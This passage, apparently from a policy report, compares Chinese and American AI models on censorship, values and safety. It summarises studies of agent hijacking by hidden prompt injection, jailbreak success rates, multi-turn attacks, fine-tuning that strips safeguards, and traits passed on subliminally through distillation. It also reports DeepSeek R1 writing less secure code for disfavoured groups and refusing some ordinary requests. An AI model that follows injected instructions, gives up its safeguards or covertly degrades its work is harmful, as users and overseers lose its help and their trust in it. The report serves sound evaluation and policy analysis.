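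DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English. Ko suspects deliberate propaganda aimed at foreigners. The evidence for that is weak, because the model's results differed between the two languages on only four questions. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. Ko also wrote the Chinese questions in the traditional characters common in Taiwan, which may have led the model to draw on Taiwanese text.

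### Reframing instead of refusing

Counting refusals misses answers that present Beijing's version of events as fact. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, looked for such answers in nine open-weight models that can describe images, seven of them Chinese. They collected 21,708 answers using 200 pictures, most politically sensitive in China, along with altered images and written questions. An AI judge decided whether each answer advanced the government's official account. One model described tanks near Tiananmen Square as a military parade, and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre.

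The Chinese models gave such answers 12.9 percent of the time, compared with 4.0 percent for the other two models. A second AI judge found only 1.6 times as many among the Chinese models. With just two non-Chinese models, the difference was not statistically significant. The language of the prompt had a clearer effect. Across all the models, 16 percent of answers to Chinese prompts followed the official account, compared with 6 percent of answers to English ones, and every model followed it more often in Chinese.

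Yang and colleagues also compared four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Refusals fell from 9.0 percent in the oldest to 4.6 percent in the newest, while answers that followed the official account rose from 4.8 to 33.0 percent. Length may explain part of the rise, because the newer models' answers were about four times as long and had more room for an official phrase. The true rates are probably higher, since the main judge missed more than half of the cases that a majority of human reviewers identified. The reviewers also often disagreed with one another.

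### Two surveys of moral attitudes

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used two questionnaires to study the moral attitudes of ten Chinese and ten American models.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire contains 36 statements, such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country", and respondents rate how well each describes them from 1 to 5. The statements cover care for others, equality, reward according to merit, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. The researchers also used 19 of the 290 questions in the World Values Survey, an international survey. For these, respondents rate how justifiable actions ranging from divorce to terrorism are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). For comparison, the researchers had answers to the first questionnaire from about 500 people in each country, and to the second from 2,808 Chinese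 people and 2,357 Americans.

They gave each questionnaire to each model 20 times and averaged the ratings. Some respondents give high ratings to everything, so the researchers subtracted each respondent's own average from every rating and divided the result by the spread of that respondent's ratings. They then compared the model's adjusted ratings, a, with a person's adjusted ratings, b, using cosine similarity:

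Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

A result of 1 means that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that they are opposite. Suppose a model rates divorce 7, the death penalty 4 and beating children 1. Subtracting its average of 4 leaves 3, 0 and −3. An invented American who answers 8, 5 and 2 is left with the same three numbers, so their similarity is 1 even though all the American's ratings were higher. An invented Chinese respondent who answers 3, 8 and 4 is left with −2, 3 and −1, and a similarity of about −0.19 to the model. (Dividing by the spread doesn't change these results.)

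All the models answered more like the American respondents than the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey, their similarity to Americans was on average about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18, with no significant difference between Chinese and American models. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, moved its answers only slightly towards those of Chinese people.

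A few subjects account for much of the gap. The models and the Americans gave their highest ratings to statements about caring for others, while Chinese respondents gave these only average ratings. The models and the Americans found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment less justifiable. The Chinese models rated homosexuality slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

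On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. A small lean towards Americans on this measure therefore doesn't mean much, but every model leaned much further. Five models, two of them Chinese, refused to rate some actions in the World Values Survey, such as abortion, so the main comparison on that survey covers only fifteen models.

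Haslett and colleagues suggest several reasons for the American lean. About half the text on the web is in English, and Chinese developers may have trained their models on American models' answers. Developers everywhere also train their models to be harmless, which could explain the high ratings for care. The researchers cite an earlier study that found American models more individualist and Chinese ones more collectivist, but that study tested only two models from each country and compared them with 30 Chinese students.

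### Topic, language and version

The political and moral findings are compatible because they mostly concern different subjects. Haslett and colleagues left out the World Values Survey's questions about political systems and security because the Chinese data lacked answers to some of them. Their study therefore barely covered the subjects on which Chinese models stand out. China's content rules also don't tell developers what view of divorce a model should express.

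*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared how DeepSeek and four American models rated the acceptability of conduct in various scenarios. DeepSeek's ratings differed most from the others' when the scenarios were in Mandarin and concerned institutional matters such as official corruption. The study used only one response to each prompt, so this finding needs to be replicated.

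The language of a question affects the answers of both Chinese and American models. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), 6.8 percent of DeepSeek R1's answers in the simplified characters of mainland China contained propaganda, compared with 4.8 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The gap disappeared in English. American models learn from Chinese text too, and much of that text comes from state media or has passed through censorship. Quelle and colleagues cite a study in *Nature* that found a similar effect elsewhere, with models rating governments more favourably when researchers asked in the language of a country with tighter control of its media.

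Liu and colleagues' results seem to point the other way, because the Chinese models' extra refusals for Chinese cities dropped by about 42 points when the requests were in Chinese. In Chinese, the models more often avoided a request without openly refusing, such as by recommending official channels or burying the help in qualifications. Such answers made up 23 percent of the total in Chinese and 2 percent in English. Counting them as refusals reduces the difference between the languages but doesn't remove it. A model may also respond differently to a request for help with a petition than to a question about a photograph, so models may be more censored in Chinese only on some tasks.

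The results also depend on the version. GLM-5.2 wrote most of the posts critical of China, while two DeepSeek models from the same generation differed by 23 points. A finding about "Chinese models" may be out of date, or may never have applied to the model a company is considering.

### The company's service and the downloaded weights

Some censorship happens outside the model. *Echoes of Power* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's website didn't answer 12 of the study's questions, including whether China is a democracy. In some cases a reply began to appear, then was replaced by a suggestion to change the subject. A filter that doesn't come with the downloaded weights presumably removed the model's answer.

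Filters can also mislead researchers who use a model through another company. In the test on company filings, refusals depended on both the model and the service that hosted it. The Ralph Lauren filing triggered the filter on the developer's own service for GLM-5, an earlier version of GLM-5.2. Quelle and colleagues used GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts. The model's openness in their test may be partly due to that route as well as to the newer version.

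But a filter can't explain all the censorship, because the open-weight image models also repeated official accounts. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes DeepSeek R1's censorship as partly a learned behaviour in the weights, which others can edit, and partly the result of filters around the model. Pan and Xu used programming interfaces, so their figures may understate the censorship that users of the consumer apps encounter. In manual checks, they found that some services also shut down and deleted whole conversations.

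### Do survey answers predict what a model does?

A model that rates corporal punishment 2 out of 10 may still advise a parent on how to do it. Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which they show by choosing. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites two studies that found models' stated values often differed from their choices.

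The survey method has other weaknesses. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave models World Values Survey questions in three languages. The results changed significantly depending on whether a model reasoned before answering, and on whether the researcher took its most likely answer or sampled from several. Depending on the set-up, a study could overstate or understate how closely a model resembles people. Haslett and colleagues asked models to reply with only a number, which is unlike how most people use chatbots.

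In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) tested models in a way closer to ordinary use. In late 2024 they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, then had each model rate how positive its own description was. American models working in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more positively than Chinese models working in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because the two groups differed in both language and country, this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

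The differences within each country were also large. Google's Gemini favoured figures with progressive views more than xAI's Grok did. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable towards advocates of sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model leaned towards central planning and China's own positions. It would be hard to describe a single set of values that fits both American models, or one that fits both Chinese models.

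### Is a refusal a value or a precaution?

China's content rules give a company good reason to make its model refuse anything that looks risky. That would explain well why models refuse requests to organise support for the government. A model trained for loyalty to the Party would presumably help with such a rally, but a company worried about regulators would prefer that its model not help organise crowds at all. DeepSeek R1's reasoning, as Ko quotes it, also reads more like following a rule than expressing a belief: "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle".

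Some answers take the state's side against people with an ordinary grievance, when a cautious model could have declined to comment. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that DeepSeek, when asked about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, defended both the suppression of protesting parents and limits on press coverage. A health official who asked the model for advice might act on such an answer.

A refusal leaves the user without help, at least initially, whatever the reason for it. Liu and colleagues automatically reworded the requests that Chinese models had refused in English, and got the help they wanted in about three-quarters of cases. The reason for a refusal matters more for predicting how a model will behave on other subjects. If the developer added a narrow restriction to satisfy a regulator, the model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen is weak evidence of how it would treat a patient or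 write software.

### American models on American subjects

American models also refused requests about China more often (23 percent) than requests about foreign cities (0 percent). They may have been cautious because organising a protest in China can be dangerous for the user. Some of the Chinese models' refusals could have the same cause, although their refusal rate rose far more, by 62 percentage points.

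The foreign cities in that experiment included Washington, Chicago and Boston, and the American models refused none of those requests. This is fairly good evidence that American models have no matching reluctance to help people organise lawfully at home. It isn't evidence about how they handle the subjects that most often get American companies into trouble, such as race, abortion and elections. In 2024 Google had Gemini decline questions about elections, including the American one, and three of the five models that refused items such as abortion in Haslett and colleagues' survey were American. Researchers could adapt Liu and colleagues' method by asking the same question about race or abortion in the United States and in another country. American models censor Chinese politics much less than Chinese models do, but we can't say that they treat every subject at home as freely as subjects abroad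 until someone runs that test on a wide range of subjects.

### Do the answers change readers' opinions?

AI-written text can persuade people. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* cites evidence that messages from language models shift policy attitudes about as much as messages from people do. Quelle and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when given a few facts about the people it was addressing, such as their age. They also cite another in which extra training and better prompts raised models' persuasiveness by more than half.

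In debates like these, the model argues to win. But someone who asks a Chinese model about a photograph from 1989 gets a short description that may leave out the important part, and may never ask about the subject again. No published experiment seems to have given people Chinese and American models' answers to the same questions and measured their opinions before and after.

Pan and Xu expect the effect to be largest on people who know little about the subject, since people who already know about Tiananmen are often just testing the model. That is plausible, but an experiment would need to separate refusals from reframed answers. Readers who get a refusal at least know to look elsewhere, but they have no reason to if they get a fluent description of a military parade.

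## Do Chinese developers give safety less priority than American ones?

Chinese developers generally do less about safety than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But one detailed public grading places Z.ai and Alibaba above the American developer xAI, so the gap isn't simply between countries. The leading American companies' models also do better in safety tests, though some of these tests compare American models with filters to Chinese models without them.

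A company's priorities are hard to observe from outside, but researchers can test whether its model refuses dangerous requests and how easily an attacker can take control of the model. They can also check whether the company publishes safety tests and a plan for handling dangerous abilities, and how it handles releases. A decision that puts the company at a disadvantage, such as delaying a release, is better evidence of its priorities than a test result, but there are few such decisions to study.

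### The 2025 tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. One test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or other material that an AI agent will read. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

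A company can't work out from that ratio how often its agents would be hijacked, since 12 percent against 1 percent and 60 percent against 5 percent would both fit. The jailbreak figures are clearer. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent.

DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models, though that finding concerns political content rather than misuse.

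Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A gap between 94 and 8 percent is too large to dismiss just because his department wants American AI to win.

The test set-up explains some of the gap. According to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, so its tests left out any filters on DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek published its own safety tests of R1 in *Nature* that month, eight months after releasing the model. It rated the model without its filtering system as moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and said that the filtering system made the service considerably safer.

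Missing filters may not be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss is also an open-weight model. NIST's summary gives no separate figure for gpt-oss, but Ticong reports that the American models complied with 5 to 12 percent of jailbroken requests. If gpt-oss was in that test, OpenAI's published weights resisted a common jailbreak far better than DeepSeek's.

### Two evaluations of GLM-5.2

In mid-2026 the nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

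CAISI's results from July 2026 are more mixed. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit and stated no malicious purpose.

The wording of the tasks probably accounts for much of the difference between the two evaluations. GLM-5.2 seems to react more to a stated bad intention than to the dangerous work itself, so an attacker only has to leave the intention unstated. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

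GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek had. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded against it. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. Z.ai had evidently worked on this or trained on data that helped.

For these safety tests, CAISI left the American models' filters on and ran the Chinese models without any, as someone who downloaded the weights would. This is a fair way to compare how useful the models would be to a criminal, but a less fair measure of Z.ai's effort on safety, because CAISI didn't test Z.ai's own service. CAISI also didn't run the safety tests on an American open-weight model. Doing so would have helped separate the effect of a developer's nationality from the effect of releasing the weights.

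A refusal can also do harm. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the same AI systems can help stop millions of other attacks. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different victims, since Hugging Face has skilled engineers who can use a model during an attack and most hospitals don't.

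### A test with less difference between countries

*Boiling the Frog* (2026) tests AI agents with chains of requests instead of single questions. The table gives the paper's figures for the percentage of chains about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in which the attack succeeded.

| Model | Developer's country | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | US | 40 |
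| GLM 5.1 | China | 50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | US | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | US | 100 |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | China | 100 |

The figures are all multiples of ten, which suggests there were only about ten chains, so the difference between 30 and 50 percent could easily be due to chance. The 100 percent results, which include one for a model from each country, are harder to attribute to chance. In another set of chains, about loss of human control, the attacks always succeeded against four Chinese models and two American ones.

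Haiku and Flash Lite are small, cheap models, so they don't represent the best that Anthropic and Google can do, but many businesses use such models as agents. American filters may also be less effective here, since a program that catches a dangerous request can miss the same request split into harmless-looking pieces.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what companies do as well as how their models behave. The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3. These are the overall scores for July 2026, along with the grades in two of the six areas.

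| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
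| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 (counting Google DeepMind as American, though its headquarters are in London) and the Chinese ones 0.74. Anthropic and xAI are about 2 points apart, nearly twice the gap between the two countries' averages. Knowing which company made a model would therefore be more useful to someone choosing a supplier than knowing only the company's nationality.

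All three Chinese companies got an F on risk assessment, their worst category, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside checks before release. They do better on current harms, which includes standard safety tests, privacy and the handling of incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta in that category. This pattern fits companies that work on the problems their regulators ask about and do little about catastrophic misuse.

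The Future of Life Institute reaches a similar conclusion. None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, a plan setting out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The institute thinks the companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. It calls leaving the most extreme risks entirely to the government "complete passivity".

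The index rewards disclosure, so a company that does careful work and says nothing about it will score badly. Apart from Z.ai, the Chinese companies did not answer the institute's survey, and neither did xAI or Mistral. The index also partly measures agreement with the institute's views, because one indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, though few companies of any nationality would sign it. The evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2.

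Even the highest grade was a C+. No company did better than a D+ on preventing AI from threatening humanity's survival, and Meta and xAI got an F along with all the Chinese companies. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

### Chinese commitments and research

Chinese developers have made safety promises too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu (now Z.ai) joined 15 other companies in promising to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It had not done so by mid-2026. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a Chinese industry alliance's commitments to set up safety teams and test their models for dangers. Outsiders have few ways to check whether the companies have done so.

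The Chinese government has also become more explicit about extreme risks. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, covers loss of human control and AI help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is guidance, and Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says China's binding rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic hacking or biological misuse.

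The strongest evidence of Chinese concern about safety comes from researchers. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, wrote a risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI and applied it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The framework covers where someone will use a model, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. The laboratory tested models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and AI research without human control. In each, it set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

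In February 2026, Dongrui Liu, Yi Yu and colleagues at the laboratory published an updated assessment of five risks. Other researchers in China compare models from both countries. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma, 2026) tested six systems on language and images.

This research resembles work at American and British institutes, and it is good evidence against the idea that people in China don't care about these dangers. It is weaker evidence about commercial developers, since the Shanghai laboratory doesn't decide when DeepSeek or Z.ai releases a model.

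### The release of GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai tested the model with vetted security partners during that time, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

Baptista and Chen quote the view that Chinese practice on open-weight risks is "becoming more sophisticated". Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. But only the training carries over to a downloaded copy.

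Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but the result is consistent with what CAISI and SaferAI had found for GLM-5.2, and with the joint British and American finding that Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting attacks.

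Closed American models are not secure either. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The Next Web reported that researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Google and xAI can at least block a jailbreak once they learn of it.

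Z.ai's decision to release the model is better evidence of its priorities than any refusal test. It knew that the model was good at attacking systems and released it after two weeks, whereas Anthropic had limited a comparable model, Mythos Preview, to selected defenders. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have the same tools as the few organisations Anthropic had chosen. That is a serious argument, and a company that cares about safety could make it. But it doesn't explain why the safeguards Z.ai did build were so easy to get past.

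### Does DeepSeek write worse code for groups Beijing dislikes?

Some critics suspect more deliberate harm from Chinese models. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike combined 50 programming tasks with 121 phrases describing, for example, who would use the program or where. It ran each combination five times on the downloaded model, so filters on DeepSeek's service couldn't affect the results.

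Without the added words, 19 percent of R1's programs had serious security flaws, compared with 27.2 percent when the request was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused about 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied.

The Tibet figure is less certain than it looks. Each set of words produced 250 programs. If the true rate were 19 percent throughout, any one set would have about a one in a thousand chance of reaching 27.2 percent. With 121 sets, the chance that at least one would reach it is about 11 percent. On the other hand, a high rate caused by chance would be no more likely to occur for a politically sensitive place than for any other set of words.

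CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the Party's line may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this affected its code. It didn't accuse DeepSeek of planting the flaws. Earlier CrowdStrike results, which *The Washington Post* published in September 2025, fit this explanation. When a request named the Islamic State as the user of an industrial control system, the share of flawed programs rose from 22.8 to 42.1 percent. A saboteur in Beijing would have little reason to single out that group, but the model could have learned a bad association from what is written about it, which is almost all hostile.

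These results come from one company's tests of one model, which is now nearly two years old. They need independent replication, preferably on newer Chinese models and on American models prompted with names that appear in similarly hostile contexts in American training text. Until then, the 19 percent figure is a good reason to check R1's code for any user.

### Nationality, openness, money and lag

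Lack of money may once have explained some of the shortfall. CAISI put Z.ai's 2025 revenue at only $105 million, but by July 2026 investors valued the company at about $65 billion. Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, scored about the same as Z.ai, and xAI, which had raised billions of dollars, scored lower than both.

Open release explains more, because a developer has less reason to build good filters for a model that anyone can run without them. Mistral, which also publishes weights, came last in the index. But developers can still test open models and publish the results. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this copy fell short of its threshold for high risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also assesses the risks of an open-weight model under a written framework,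 and rates the risk of losing control of Beam as limited.

American open-weight models therefore offer some evidence that the difference between countries remains, at least between OpenAI and DeepSeek in 2025. This evidence is thin because it rests on a single American model for which NIST published no separate result. Nobody seems to have run the same safety tests on GLM-5.3 and an equally capable American open-weight model.

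Being behind can also make less care seem necessary. Beam's developer took into account that people could already get comparable abilities elsewhere, and a company that trails the leaders by several months can often make the same argument. The argument is sound when the earlier model was just as easy to misuse. It didn't apply to GLM-5.3, because criminals couldn't download Mythos Preview, the earlier model with similar abilities.

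The remaining difference may have more to do with Chinese law than with Chinese developers' beliefs. The law requires developers to pass detailed tests on political content but has no comparable requirement on hacking or biological weapons. That could change quickly. In July 2026, analysts thought Beijing might soon regulate open-weight models more strictly, according to *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026). If new rules required developers to test for dangerous abilities before publishing weights, Chinese companies might overtake some American ones on risk assessment, whatever their own priorities.

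## Do a model's values stay with it when others copy or retrain it?

Anyone who has a model's weights can change most of what people call its values, often cheaply, but users who don't retrain it get the values its developer gave it. The effects of distillation are less predictable. DeepSeek's censorship mostly did not carry over to the smaller models it distilled from R1, yet in laboratory experiments models have picked up attitudes by training on another model's answers to ordinary science questions.

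The White House wants to spread American open models, but this would spread American values only if those values survive in the copies people download. If the values are easy to remove, a rival gets the model's abilities without them. Censorship in Chinese models is likewise a weaker reason to avoid them if a company can train it away.

### How easily further training changes a model

In their review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. People have already published thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. Training on harmless data also sometimes accidentally weakens a model's refusals.

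Researchers have tried to build models that resist such changes, and often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked these models, the best lasted several hundred training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). Methods that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. Most of this evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, so newer methods may do better. But even a model that resisted thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to change, according to Casper and colleagues. The largest models would cost far more to retrain.

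The most durable method available to developers is to leave dangerous material out of the training text. This can keep a model ignorant of a whole scientific field, but it doesn't durably control simple tendencies, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests. Most of the "values" in this debate are such tendencies, so the method is poorly suited to preserving them.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how easily further training reverses political opinions. They trained eleven copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of Democrats' and Republicans' answers to survey questions on which most members of the two parties disagree. They scored each copy as D / (D + R), where D is the number of questions it answered like most Democrats and R the number it answered like most Republicans. A score of 0.5 means the copy favoured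 neither party.

The copies' scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. Further fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of answers brought them all to 0.5. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, another common method, worked less well. An even mix barely moved the copies, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers.

Reversed opinions were also less stable. The researchers partly undid the last stage of training in copies that had switched from Republican to Democratic answers. In one set of these copies, 59 percent of the Democratic answers turned Republican again. Copies that had given Republican answers throughout hardly changed. A buyer who tested only the finished models' answers would have missed this difference.

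### Perplexity's version of DeepSeek R1

The best-known retrained Chinese model is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that the American AI search company Perplexity released in early 2025. Perplexity said it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship", eWeek reports. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model with 40,000 prompts about them in several languages.

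Perplexity then tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, using human reviewers and AI judges to estimate how likely it was to evade a question or sanitise the answer. According to Perplexity's description on Hugging Face, *R1 1776*, the model kept R1's ability in mathematics and reasoning.

Naseh and colleagues checked the result with 10,030 questions that the original R1 had censored, usually by giving a stock answer favourable to China. R1 1776 censored none of them, but it may have become less accurate. The researchers got past the original R1's censorship and compared its answers with R1 1776's on 600 of the questions. One AI judge rated the original more accurate 58 percent of the time, and another 62.5 percent. For example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. This evidence is only moderately strong, because the judges were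 AI models and the researchers were comparing Perplexity's approach with their own.

The original R1 could already give good answers but withheld them, so Perplexity mostly had to retrain it to stop withholding. If a developer had removed every mention of the 1989 killings from a model's training text, retraining would also have to teach the model the facts.

Some of the censorship also came back after compression. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. When compressed to 8 bits per weight, it refused ten groups of topics that the uncompressed version discussed. Asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the uncompressed version described the protests, while the compressed one replied that it could not answer. Perplexity's service had been running a compressed version, a problem the company had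 fixed by 8 April 2025.

Retraining may have changed many weights so slightly that rounding during compression erased the changes. That would fit the finding that reversed opinions are less stable, though Rager and colleagues did not establish the cause. Losing the changes matters because people with few chips are the most likely to run compressed models. Hugging Face listed 12 compressed versions of R1 1776 in late 2025. Anyone using one would need to test that version, since Perplexity's results may not apply to it.

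### How much censorship DeepSeek's distilled models inherited

DeepSeek made six smaller models by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 samples from R1. If R1's answers carried its censorship, these models should censor too. Naseh and colleagues gave them the 10,030 questions and found that each model censored only 0.15 to 0.30 percent, or about 15 to 30 questions. Ko cites this study as evidence that R1's censorship transfers to distilled models, which is true, but Ko doesn't mention how rarely it appeared.

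Rager and colleagues found more censorship in the largest of the six models, which DeepSeek had built from Llama. It refused requests about Taiwan, human rights and China's political system, while the Llama model they tested for comparison answered them. Their method searched for subjects that trigger refusals, so it can't measure how often an ordinary question would trigger one. That may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies, but they are hard to reconcile fully.

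What a distilled model inherits probably depends heavily on what its developer copies. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 such answers, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell. It also began to censor other political subjects. A model trained only on copied mathematics may therefore inherit very little censorship, but a few dozen political answers left in the data by accident could be enough to pass it on.

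### Attitudes hidden in unrelated text

A model can also pass on traits through text that has nothing to do with them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a student model on them. The student then named that animal as its favourite more often.

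Cloud and colleagues found this effect only when the teacher and student had started as the same model. They suggest that two models with the same starting weights respond to training in similar ways. Training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject then tends to move its weights toward the teacher's, which makes it more like the teacher even on subjects the training text never mentions.

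Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the effect doesn't require a shared starting model but is much weaker without one. They used very small models and compared each student with others trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97 percent of students favoured the teacher's favourite animal more than any comparison student did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training text, only 19 percent did, and the median increase was under one point.

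*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that training on number lists did not transfer a preference between larger models from different countries, the American OLMo and the Chinese Qwen. Qwen named cats 2.0 percent of the time before training on lists from a cat-loving OLMo and 1.2 percent afterwards. The reverse experiment, with Qwen as the teacher, also showed no transfer.

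The effect may be fragile even between identical models. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, though Tang and colleagues did produce it by training all the weights of a tiny model. It is also unclear how much we can learn about a model's values from its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that such experiments can't distinguish a student model that has learned to prefer owls from one that has only learned to mention them.

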